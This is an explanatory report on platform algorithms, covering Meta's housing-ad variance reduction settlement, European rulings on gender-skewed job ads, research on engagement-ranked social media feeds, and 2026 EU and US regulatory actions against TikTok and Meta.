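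The coverage targets also count every ad equally once it passes the minimum size, so an ad with 1,000 showings counts as much as one with a million. Meta could meet the targets by correcting small ads and leaving large ones alone. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers took about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion showings in total. The 10% race target lets 19% of ads miss the limit. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 79% of all showings, compared with about 19% if they were a random selection.

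This calculation assumes that spending on housing ads is about as uneven as spending on political ads. It shows what the agreement permits, but it is not evidence that Meta favored small ads. A reviewer could check whether Meta did so by comparing the sizes of the ads that met the limit with the sizes of those that missed it. The researchers also suggest separate coverage targets for small and large ads, which would stop a platform from meeting its obligations with small ads alone.

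Finally, the targets don't prevent leveling down, so Meta could comply just by showing housing ads less often to the group that had been seeing more of them. It would help to require at least as many total showings as there would be without the VRS. A minimum number of people reached would be better still, because Meta could meet a minimum for showings by repeating an ad to the same users.

Meta could also bear some of the cost of showing housing, job and credit ads to a more balanced audience. The researchers suggest changing how total value affects the price of these ads, so that advertisers don't pay the full cost. Meta would then earn less each time it showed one, which is probably why a regulator would need to push it to make the change.

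### Splitting the budget

To test whether the higher cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with a $20 VRS campaign aimed at all four groups. They again ran 36 tests, and in the vast majority the split campaigns reached more people in every group at a lower cost per person.

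The researchers did not establish why splitting worked better. One plausible reason is that each small campaign can reach the cheapest viewers within its own group, while the VRS has to shift bids using signals that only partly track race and gender. The result shows that a better-balanced audience does not have to be smaller than the one the VRS delivers.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, though. If a thousand showings cost $12 for women and $8 for men, spending $10 on each group buys about 830 showings to women and 1,250 to men. The platform would have to spend more on reaching women to equalize the showings, and someone would have to decide whether the advertiser should pay for that.

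The legal difficulty is more serious. Advertisers can't target housing ads by gender and usually don't know their audience's race, so the researchers propose that Meta split the budgets for them, using the same race estimates as the VRS. But the VRS uses those estimates only for group totals. To split a budget, Meta would have to place each user in a racial category and use it to decide which campaign could reach her. The government's complaint had called classifying users by protected characteristics disparate treatment. A court might view classification differently when its purpose is to include people, but Meta would be taking a considerable risk, and the risk is greater now that federal agencies are suspicious of race-conscious remedies.

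Imana and colleagues suggest a setting that would avoid this problem by letting users turn off relevance optimization for housing, job and credit ads while leaving it on for entertainment and products. The setting would not remove the price effect that Lambrecht and Tucker found, because a cosmetics company could still outbid an employer for women's attention. Users can also search active housing ads in Meta's public ad library, which the settlement required Meta to maintain. That helps people who are already looking for a home, but not people who might have moved if they had seen the right ad.

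### After June 27, 2026

The court's supervision was due to end on June 27, 2026, four years after the settlement took effect, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. It is not publicly clear whether the VRS is still running. Austin's page about the VRS, which Meta had updated several times in 2023, gave no indication in July 2026 that the system had ended or would continue. Meta's advertising help page still had special categories for housing, job and financial ads in August, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. But those categories also restrict targeting, so Meta could keep them without still correcting delivery. Meta's separate August agreement with 52 attorneys general concerns young users, according to ABC13 Houston's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction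 trial* (2026).

Meta has some reason to leave the system on, since it has already paid to build it and switching it off could bring new lawsuits and bad publicity. But housing advertisers would get larger audiences for their money without the system, and the settlement, if it expired on schedule, no longer requires Meta to meet any variance target or pay for a reviewer.

The Fair Housing Act still applies. The government gave up its claims from before the settlement and promised not to bring related ones while the settlement was in force, but it could now sue over Meta's later conduct. It seems unlikely to bring a disparate-impact suit while the administration opposes that theory, though private groups still can under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

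Private groups are also challenging the delivery of ads that the VRS never covered. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization, sued Meta in a District of Columbia court. It alleges that Meta steered ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public colleges toward white users, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The case was still open in September 2025.

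Anyone can repeat the paired tests to check whether Facebook still corrects racial skew in the delivery of housing ads. Imana and colleagues used only tools available to ordinary advertisers, and at $20 an ad, their 36 main pairs would have cost $1,440. However, only Meta could provide figures for the whole platform.

### European rulings on job ads

European complaints have focused on the predictions that match jobs to people. The campaign group Global Witness ran job ads in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. KVIA reports that Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. Women's rights groups in the Netherlands and France then filed complaints.

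On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's ads in Europe, had engaged in prohibited gender discrimination. According to MediaLaws, the complainants had asked whether the subsidiary discriminated indirectly by gender and age. Indirect discrimination is roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* reports that the Institute found the ad algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing women ads for typically female professions. The Institute told Meta to revise the algorithm.

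The Dutch body ruled against Meta partly because the company had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. Placing that burden on the company matters when only the company has the data. In the United States, the Justice Department's 2026 memo on employment law would put the burden on the plaintiff. The Dutch approach gives a platform a reason to test its own system and keep the results, since it may lose if it has nothing to present.

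France's independent rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, finding that Facebook's system treated users differently by gender when showing job ads and that this was indirect sex discrimination. It recommended that Meta's Irish and French companies deliver job ads without discriminating. Meta rejected the ruling, according to LexisNexis' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

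Both bodies left Meta to work out how to comply. The VRS is an obvious candidate, but in the US audit it barely changed the delivery of ads labeled as employment. It would also have to balance audiences in every occupation, including those likely to attract far more applicants of one sex than the other. A target based on qualified job seekers would suit employers better than one based on everyone who uses Facebook. But Meta would need to know who is qualified, and inferring that from past jobs and clicks could bring back the stereotypes that led to the complaints.

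## Social media feeds: what users click and what they say they want

On Facebook, predicted clicks help decide who sees a job ad. Similar predictions set the order of ordinary posts in a feed, where advertisers don't bid and the ranking depends on what the platform chooses to measure. Most large platforms rank these posts by engagement, which can favor posts users say they would rather not see.

### How predictions become a feed

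The platform first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, its software predicts the chance that this user will take each of several actions. It then multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

**Score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted chance of the action)**

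In April 2023 Twitter, renamed X that July, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues' *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter had recently published much of its code and a set of weights. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered as much as 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by CSMaP, a research center at New York University. Reporting a tweet had a weight of about −369, according to helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

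In this example, the weights are Twitter's and the predictions are invented:

| | Weight | Bicycle repair guide | Insult to a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a retweet | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 27 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Chance of a reply that the author answers | 75 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a report | −369 | 0% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.28** | **0.62** |
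| Viewers who want more posts like it | | 70% | 30% |

The insult ranks higher because a 3% chance of a reply outweighs a 10% chance of a like. The predictions may be perfectly accurate, but the calculation doesn't use the last row. Cutting the weight on replies from 27 to 13 would put the repair guide narrowly ahead. A second report of the insult per 1,000 viewers would do the same, but most people who dislike a post will argue with it or scroll past rather than report it.

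X still adds up weighted predictions, but it has replaced the software that makes them. It published the new code on January 20, 2026, after Elon Musk promised updates every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports. The predictions now come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which X adapted from the Grok-1 language model. On May 15, X (2026) released more code, adding components for ads and for analyzing what posts contain. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the published code, counts about sixty predicted actions, from copying a post's link to muting its author, and a like has the smallest positive weight.

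This code reveals less than earlier versions did. Twitter's 2023 system relied on hundreds of hand-designed features, and outsiders could look for suspicious ones. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* quotes Gregor Wiedemann as saying that earlier versions directly showed a preference for Musk's own posts. If the new model has learned a similar preference from its training data, it will not be visible in the code. The main field experiments on X's feed ran between 2023 and early 2025, before this release, so they are better evidence about ranking by engagement in general than about X's current feed.

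### Potato chips and salad

Platforms usually take a click as a sign that the user wants more of the same. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even on a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. An emptied bowl of salad would have been a safe sign that the guest wanted more.

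In their model, each user has two sets of preferences. Her considered side, system 2, gets an average value of v from each item while she remains interested. By staying, she gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she is still interested with probability q. Her impulsive side, system 1, just reacts. After each item, it carries her on to the next one with probability p, whether or not system 2 wants to leave.

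An average session therefore has 1/(1 − q) items before she loses interest, followed by p/(1 − p) more that she sees only because she couldn't stop. She gets no value from those extra items but still gives up W for each one:

**Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)**

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.3 and q is 0.9, and the platform gradually makes its content harder to put down:

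| Pull on impulse (p) | Items while interested | Extra items | Session length | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.80 | She stays away | | 0 | 0 |

Sessions are longest when the user gains nothing overall from her visits. If the feed pulled her in any more strongly, visiting would leave her worse off, so on reflection she would decide not to open the app at all. As the feed's pull grows, the company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse, which Kleinberg and his colleagues compare to quitting "cold turkey".

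Better content can lengthen sessions too. If p stays at 0 but q rises to about 0.917, the user stays interested for 12 items on average and her welfare rises to 3.6. In the third row of the table she also sees 12 items, but her welfare is only 1. The platform can't use session length to tell these two cases apart.

A platform need not avoid all gripping content, because such content may also be more valuable, in which case some pull does the user good. If v equals 1.3 + 0.4p, the user's welfare rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.87. The effect of a feature such as autoplay would also depend on the content, just as automatic refills do more harm with chips than with salad.

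The model assumes that a person's considered preferences are her real ones, which not everyone will accept. Someone who plans to watch lectures but watches comedy may have been wrong about what she would enjoy. The model also doesn't show how much of a real feed consists of posts that users click on but wouldn't choose on reflection. Measuring this requires asking users about particular posts.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

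Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. Some people took part up to four times, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys.

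The chronological list matters because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, an angry feed may be what they asked for. Comparing the chronological list with the algorithm's list shows what the algorithm added to that choice.

| Average rating | Most recent tweets | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% |
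| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Wants to see such tweets, all topics (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political only (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The algorithm favored angrier, more partisan and more hostile tweets, and anger stood out most among the political ones. After reading the tweets it chose, people felt worse about the other political side and slightly better about their own. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than readers, labeled the tweets.

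Users' own ratings were more favorable to the algorithm. They slightly preferred its tweets overall, and those tweets made them happier as well as angrier. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological feed's selection. The drop in the last row is equivalent to about five or six of every 100 answers changing from "yes" to "indifferent". Users still wanted most of the political tweets they saw.

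The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet on the list, while in ordinary use they would have scrolled past many. The study compared the lists at one moment, so it can't show how people's views or habits changed over time.

### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built the feed users seemed to be asking for. They pooled each person's roughly twenty tweets, scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this list had less anger, sadness and anxiety, and was less partisan and less hostile.

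But nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. The new list contained less hostility toward the reader's own group, but about as much toward the opponents. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this list and Twitter's.

Ranking by stated preference doesn't always increase favoritism toward one's own group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook by Agan and co-authors, who defined groups by race or religion. In that research, ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Perhaps people see favoring their own race as a habit to resist but are comfortable preferring their own party.

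A different tie-breaking rule may be a simple fix. Readers said "yes" to at least half the tweets on average, so many tweets tied for a place in the top ten, and the original list broke these ties at random. When the researchers broke them in favor of tweets without hostility toward political opponents, the list became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. This ranking puts the user's stated preferences first and uses a social goal only to choose among tweets she rated equally.

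These results come from about twenty tweets per person, around half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform choosing from thousands might find polite posts from the other side that readers would welcome. This part of the study was also exploratory, and no participant used the alternative feed.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

Ratings of single posts don't show whether a feed changes people. The first large experiments on that question took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to alter what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. They published the main results in 2023. Some users got a chronological feed, while others saw no reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes or on affective polarization, which is hostility toward supporters of the other party (Stray,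 Baker and colleagues, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). A related study that removed political ads found no detectable effect either.

These null results are strong evidence that changing a feed for a few weeks or months does not calm people down, but weaker evidence that the algorithm never had an effect, because the participants had already been using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when the algorithm is switched on. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the algorithm's feed and a chronological one, and 24% of the participants were using the chronological feed when the study began. The researchers paid people to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

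Switching the algorithm on made people more engaged and moved their political opinions to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarization, party loyalty or reported wellbeing.

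Posts in the algorithm's feed had several times as many likes, reposts and comments as those in the chronological feed. The algorithm showed a smaller share of posts from news organizations (11% versus 27%) and larger shares from political activists (27% versus 22%) and entertainment accounts (52% versus 42%). Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because people follow accounts the algorithm shows them. People who started using the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who left it kept following the accounts they had found there, so the algorithm still influenced their chronological feeds. This would explain why the Meta experiments found no effect. If the algorithm also influenced whom Milli and colleagues' participants followed, the chronological list used for comparison already contained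 some of its effect, and the study understates the total.

The explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, and only about 1,200 participants started with that feed. Opinions seem to have moved mainly among Republicans and independents. The rightward shift may also be specific to X in 2023, since a platform with different users or a different owner could promote different politics.

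### Moving hostile posts without removing the algorithm

A chronological feed is a crude alternative, because it discards the algorithm's useful predictions along with the harmful ones. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested a much narrower change. A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts that expressed at least four of the eight far down the feed for some participants and inserted more such posts for others.

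In the experiment, 1,256 people used X normally for three days in the summer of 2024 and then used it with changed feeds for a week. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also fell in the first group and rose in the second by about 4 or 5 points out of 100 while people were using the feed, but those differences had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants said they had noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving answers to please the researchers.

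Stray and colleagues ran a longer and broader test. They held a competition for ranking algorithms, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. Their extension changed the desktop feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 participants either kept their usual feeds or got one of the following:

- Posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning move up.
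- The same posts move up, and insults and moral outrage move down.
- Posts that defy political stereotypes replace some political content.
- Posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value replace some political content.
- News from 95 credible sources with varied politics appears among the usual posts.

Taken together, the five algorithms reduced the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own side. The gap had been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the effect reversed about two and a half years of growth. Only the algorithm that also moved insults down and the one that added news had significant effects by themselves.

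Some doubt remains about this effect because the researchers tested ten main outcomes. Even if the algorithms had no effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual 5% threshold. The evidence is stronger because all five algorithms had effects in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found a shift of similar size, although they measured only warmth toward the other party. The algorithms did not significantly change wellbeing, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Even the people who got extra news did not know significantly more about the news.

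Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. This may be because news can be depressing and surprising political posts can be unpleasant. These algorithms also showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow, perhaps in place of ones they valued. Adding news therefore served a public goal but made the platforms somewhat worse for users. The algorithm that moved insults down and constructive posts up reduced polarization without a significant decline in reported experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

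Two other recent experiments found benefits. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes one in which a ranking designed to bridge political divides sometimes increased agreement between liberals and conservatives, and a second ranking made people's factual judgments more accurate. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* tested a new ranking on the social network Bluesky. The ranking gave users a more accurate idea of what other people considered normal, and they enjoyed the platform just as much.

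### The platforms' case for engagement

Engagement has practical advantages as an objective. A platform can record it constantly and at almost no cost, while few users answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. It also brings in revenue, since more time in the app means more space for ads. And it is some guide to what people want. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and in Twitter's internal experiments people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed.

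Gauthier and colleagues' results show that an engagement-ranked feed isn't politically neutral, so a company that leaves the weights alone is still choosing what to promote. This weakens one argument a platform could make against changing them, that it has no business deciding which posts are good for its users. Ranking posts to reduce polarization still raises serious ethical questions, as Stray and colleagues accept, because it means deliberately changing how people feel about politics.

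The commercial argument is strongest against chronological feeds, which lowered engagement in the Meta study. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, engagement also fell slightly among people who switched the algorithm off, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

Narrower changes seem to reduce engagement less. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But among people who saw fewer hostile posts, the repost rate was 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and the like rate was 4.2%, compared with 5.0%. Differences that large would matter to a platform if they were real, and a week-long study of this size isn't enough to tell whether they are.

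The longer experiment gives a better estimate. Average active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The title of the team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, is accurate for X but too favorable for Facebook and Reddit. Results also varied between algorithms. The one that favored posts that appeal to both parties reduced time on X and had no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit.

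An outsider's changes may have increased viewing time on X because the feed was not already maximizing it. X's published formula rewards replies and reposts, and a feed full of arguments could attract many of both while making some people leave sooner. Whatever the reason, the increase undermines the assumption that any improvement for society must reduce a platform's usage.

None of these experiments shows what would happen if a whole platform changed its ranking. The extensions worked only on desktop computers, though most people use social media on their phones. Politicians and influencers also had no reason to post differently, because almost everyone's feed stayed the same. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarization if creators adapt to a feed that rewards constructive posts. Creators could also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking measures, as they do with engagement.

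### Users who try to steer their feeds

Regulators have started to challenge feeds built for engagement, and users have found ways to influence what their feeds show. The most direct is to tell the platform what they don't want. Twitter's 2023 formula gave negative feedback a high weight, so spending a few minutes marking unwanted tweets could improve a feed, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. The institute would prefer platforms to offer clearer controls.

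Users can also try to train their feeds by changing what they click. Someone who wants more woodworking videos might like and finish every one, including those that bore her. This takes effort and requires resisting the impulses that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan describe. A person who can't stop watching celebrity gossip, for example, will find it hard to skip those videos to change her feed.

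Some people try to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users in which 32 said they had interacted with a post, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Organized campaigns ask supporters to like and share work by creators they believe a platform is suppressing.

Fedorova and colleagues modeled when such a campaign can work. Many recommender systems predict one person's tastes from those of similar people. If the system has limited data, it learns the strongest patterns first and may miss a small group with unusual tastes, who then get the same popular items as everyone else. When enough mainstream users rate a niche item highly, the system can detect the pattern and starts recommending the item to the people who really want it. If the mainstream users overdo it, the system predicts that they want niche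 items too, and their own recommendations get worse.

The researchers tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and review books. They simulated a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers also added books by a few lesser-known authors. Recommendations for niche readers improved considerably, while overall accuracy barely changed. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but a real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers, so it doesn't establish that ordinary campaigns succeed.

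In the model, a successful campaign also benefits a platform that maximizes engagement, because participants click and rate more than they otherwise would. They may intend this extra activity as a protest against the algorithm, but in the company's figures it would look as if people enjoyed the feed.

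## TikTok and Meta: regulators challenge feeds built for engagement

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, also thinks that platforms read too much into what people watch. On November 6, 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Commission officials knew of no other regulator that had taken this kind of action against engagement-based recommendations.

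In August 2026 Meta settled US states' lawsuits over young people's use of Facebook and Instagram, mainly by agreeing to limit when and for how long teenagers can use the apps. The Commission, by contrast, wants TikTok to change what its algorithm learns from.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. Three of these duties concern recommender systems:

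- Under Article 34, a platform must assess the "systemic" risks of its service, such as harm to minors or to people's mental health, and consider how its recommender system contributes to them.
- Under Article 35, it must reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.
- Under Article 38, it must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like.

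None of these articles sets a limit on how many similar videos a platform can show. Each platform writes its own risk assessment, and the Commission then has to show where the assessment or the safeguards fall short. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that this puts regulators at a disadvantage and that companies should have to prove they meet binding design standards. Article 38 lets users opt out of personalization, but a platform can keep the personalized feed as the default.

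### The findings against TikTok

The European Commission opened its investigation into TikTok in February 2024. On February 6, 2026, it announced preliminary findings on what it calls addictive design, meaning infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) argues that a constant supply of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode" and can lead to compulsive use. The Commission found that TikTok had disregarded warning signs, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it, and that users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system.

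TikTok called these findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission added findings about the safety of minors' accounts, which minors can make public (IDPC, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The November findings concern the ranking itself. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". Officials told reporters that one such video could seem harmless, but hundreds or thousands in a row could damage someone's mental health. Martin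 reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design.

TikTok's "dispersion" software is meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes, and users can refresh their feeds or mark a video "not interested". The Commission considers dispersion ineffective. It says that refreshing helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. It wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want, rather than on signals such as how long they watch.

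TikTok told the news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (quoted in Dittmer).

The Commission has not made a final decision in any of these matters. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators, according to IT-Online. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, doesn't publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine near $11 billion. Judging by earlier DSA cases, the process could take a year or more.

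### How a steady preference can fill a feed

When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok's system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more of them, according to a Commission press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

An invented example shows how this could compound. A girl sees 100 videos a day, and on the first day five are about dieting. She always finishes 80% of dieting videos and 40% of everything else. Each night the algorithm sets dieting's share of the next day's feed to its share of the videos she finished that day.

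| Day | Dieting videos shown | Dieting videos finished | All videos finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 42 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 | 47 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 52 |
| 5 | 46 | 37 | 58 |
| 6 | 63 | 50 | 65 |

The user's tastes don't change, and she is always twice as likely to finish a dieting video as any other. But each night the algorithm applies that preference again to a feed that already reflects it, so dieting videos take up more and more of the feed. She now finishes 50% more videos than when she started, which looks like success to the company.

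In this example, the ratio of dieting videos to other videos doubles each day. If pressing "not interested" halved that ratio once, it would set the feed back one day. Refreshing the feed would return it to five dieting videos, but five days later she would be back at 63. TikTok's real controls may work differently, but the example shows how a control can change the feed immediately without stopping the feedback loop.

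The result also depends on how often the viewer finishes dieting videos. If she finished them no more often than other videos, their number would stay at five. If she finished 44% of them instead of 80%, it would reach only about eight by the sixth day. Real recommender systems use many other signals and mix in new topics, so a feed is unlikely to narrow this fast or this smoothly.

### The algorithm or the viewer?

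Amnesty International has published two major studies of TikTok. Dittmer writes that in some cases a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. This is good evidence that the feed can narrow quickly for someone who keeps engaging with sad videos, but it doesn't show how many children watch that way or what those children would have found through search or friends.

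The Commission's investigation was much larger, but officials keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. So independent researchers can't repeat the tests, although TikTok can challenge the evidence. The public statements also don't include an estimate of how many users end up in rabbit holes.

Experiments on other platforms suggest that users' own choices play a larger role. In the Twitter study described in the previous section, the algorithm raised the share of politically hostile tweets by only about a third compared with what followed accounts were already posting. In the 2020 election experiments, changing users' feeds had no detectable effect on their political attitudes, though the later experiment on X suggests that the algorithm also influences whom people follow.

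Those studies measured political effects on networks where people build much of their feed by following others. TikTok relies more on recommending videos from strangers, so what a person watches shapes the feed more, and following different accounts offers less protection. The small political effects are not evidence that repeated videos about self-harm are harmless.

A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few users. Suppose that 2 in every 100 users behave like the girl in the example, while dieting videos stay at 5% of everyone else's feed. By the sixth day, dieting videos make up most of those two users' feeds, but the average across all users has risen only from 5% to about 6%, so a study that reported only the average would find very little. Researchers looking for rabbit holes need to report the most concentrated feeds separately, especially those of young people.

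### The parallel case against Facebook and Instagram

On July 10, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of addictive design on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The features at issue were the same as in the February case against TikTok.

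The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add real screen-time breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and argues that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. The phrase "less engagement-oriented" gives Meta little guidance. Cutting the weight on replies by a tenth would make its feed less engagement-oriented, but most users might not notice.

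### What Meta agreed to in the United States

The US case ended without a ruling on whether Meta had done anything wrong. State attorneys general alleged that Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use by children and teenagers, and had misled families about the risks. A trial began in California on August 18, 2026. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight days later Meta settled with 52 attorneys general while denying the allegations. A federal judge approved the main settlement, according to China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026).

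Some of the terms will become stricter if Meta's competitors accept similar ones. Meta (2026) gives these figures:

| | From the start | If TikTok and YouTube join |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours across both apps | 1 hour per app |
| Default overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long these limits last | 5 years | 10 years |
| Meta's total payments over 10 years | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

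Only a parent can lift the time limits, which don't apply to direct messages. If Meta counts time on each app separately, a teenager could still reach two hours a day under the stricter limit by using both apps for an hour each. According to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), the states put the maximum payment at about $17 billion, which is lower than Meta's total because Meta includes a separate agreement with Texas.

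Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts, and interrupt teenagers with prompts after 15 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and choose a chronological feed that Meta's algorithm doesn't personalize. The privacy group EPIC notes that parents can require either setting. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) says that teenagers' accounts will get the new protections over four to six months, and that Meta has a year to improve how it identifies users' ages.

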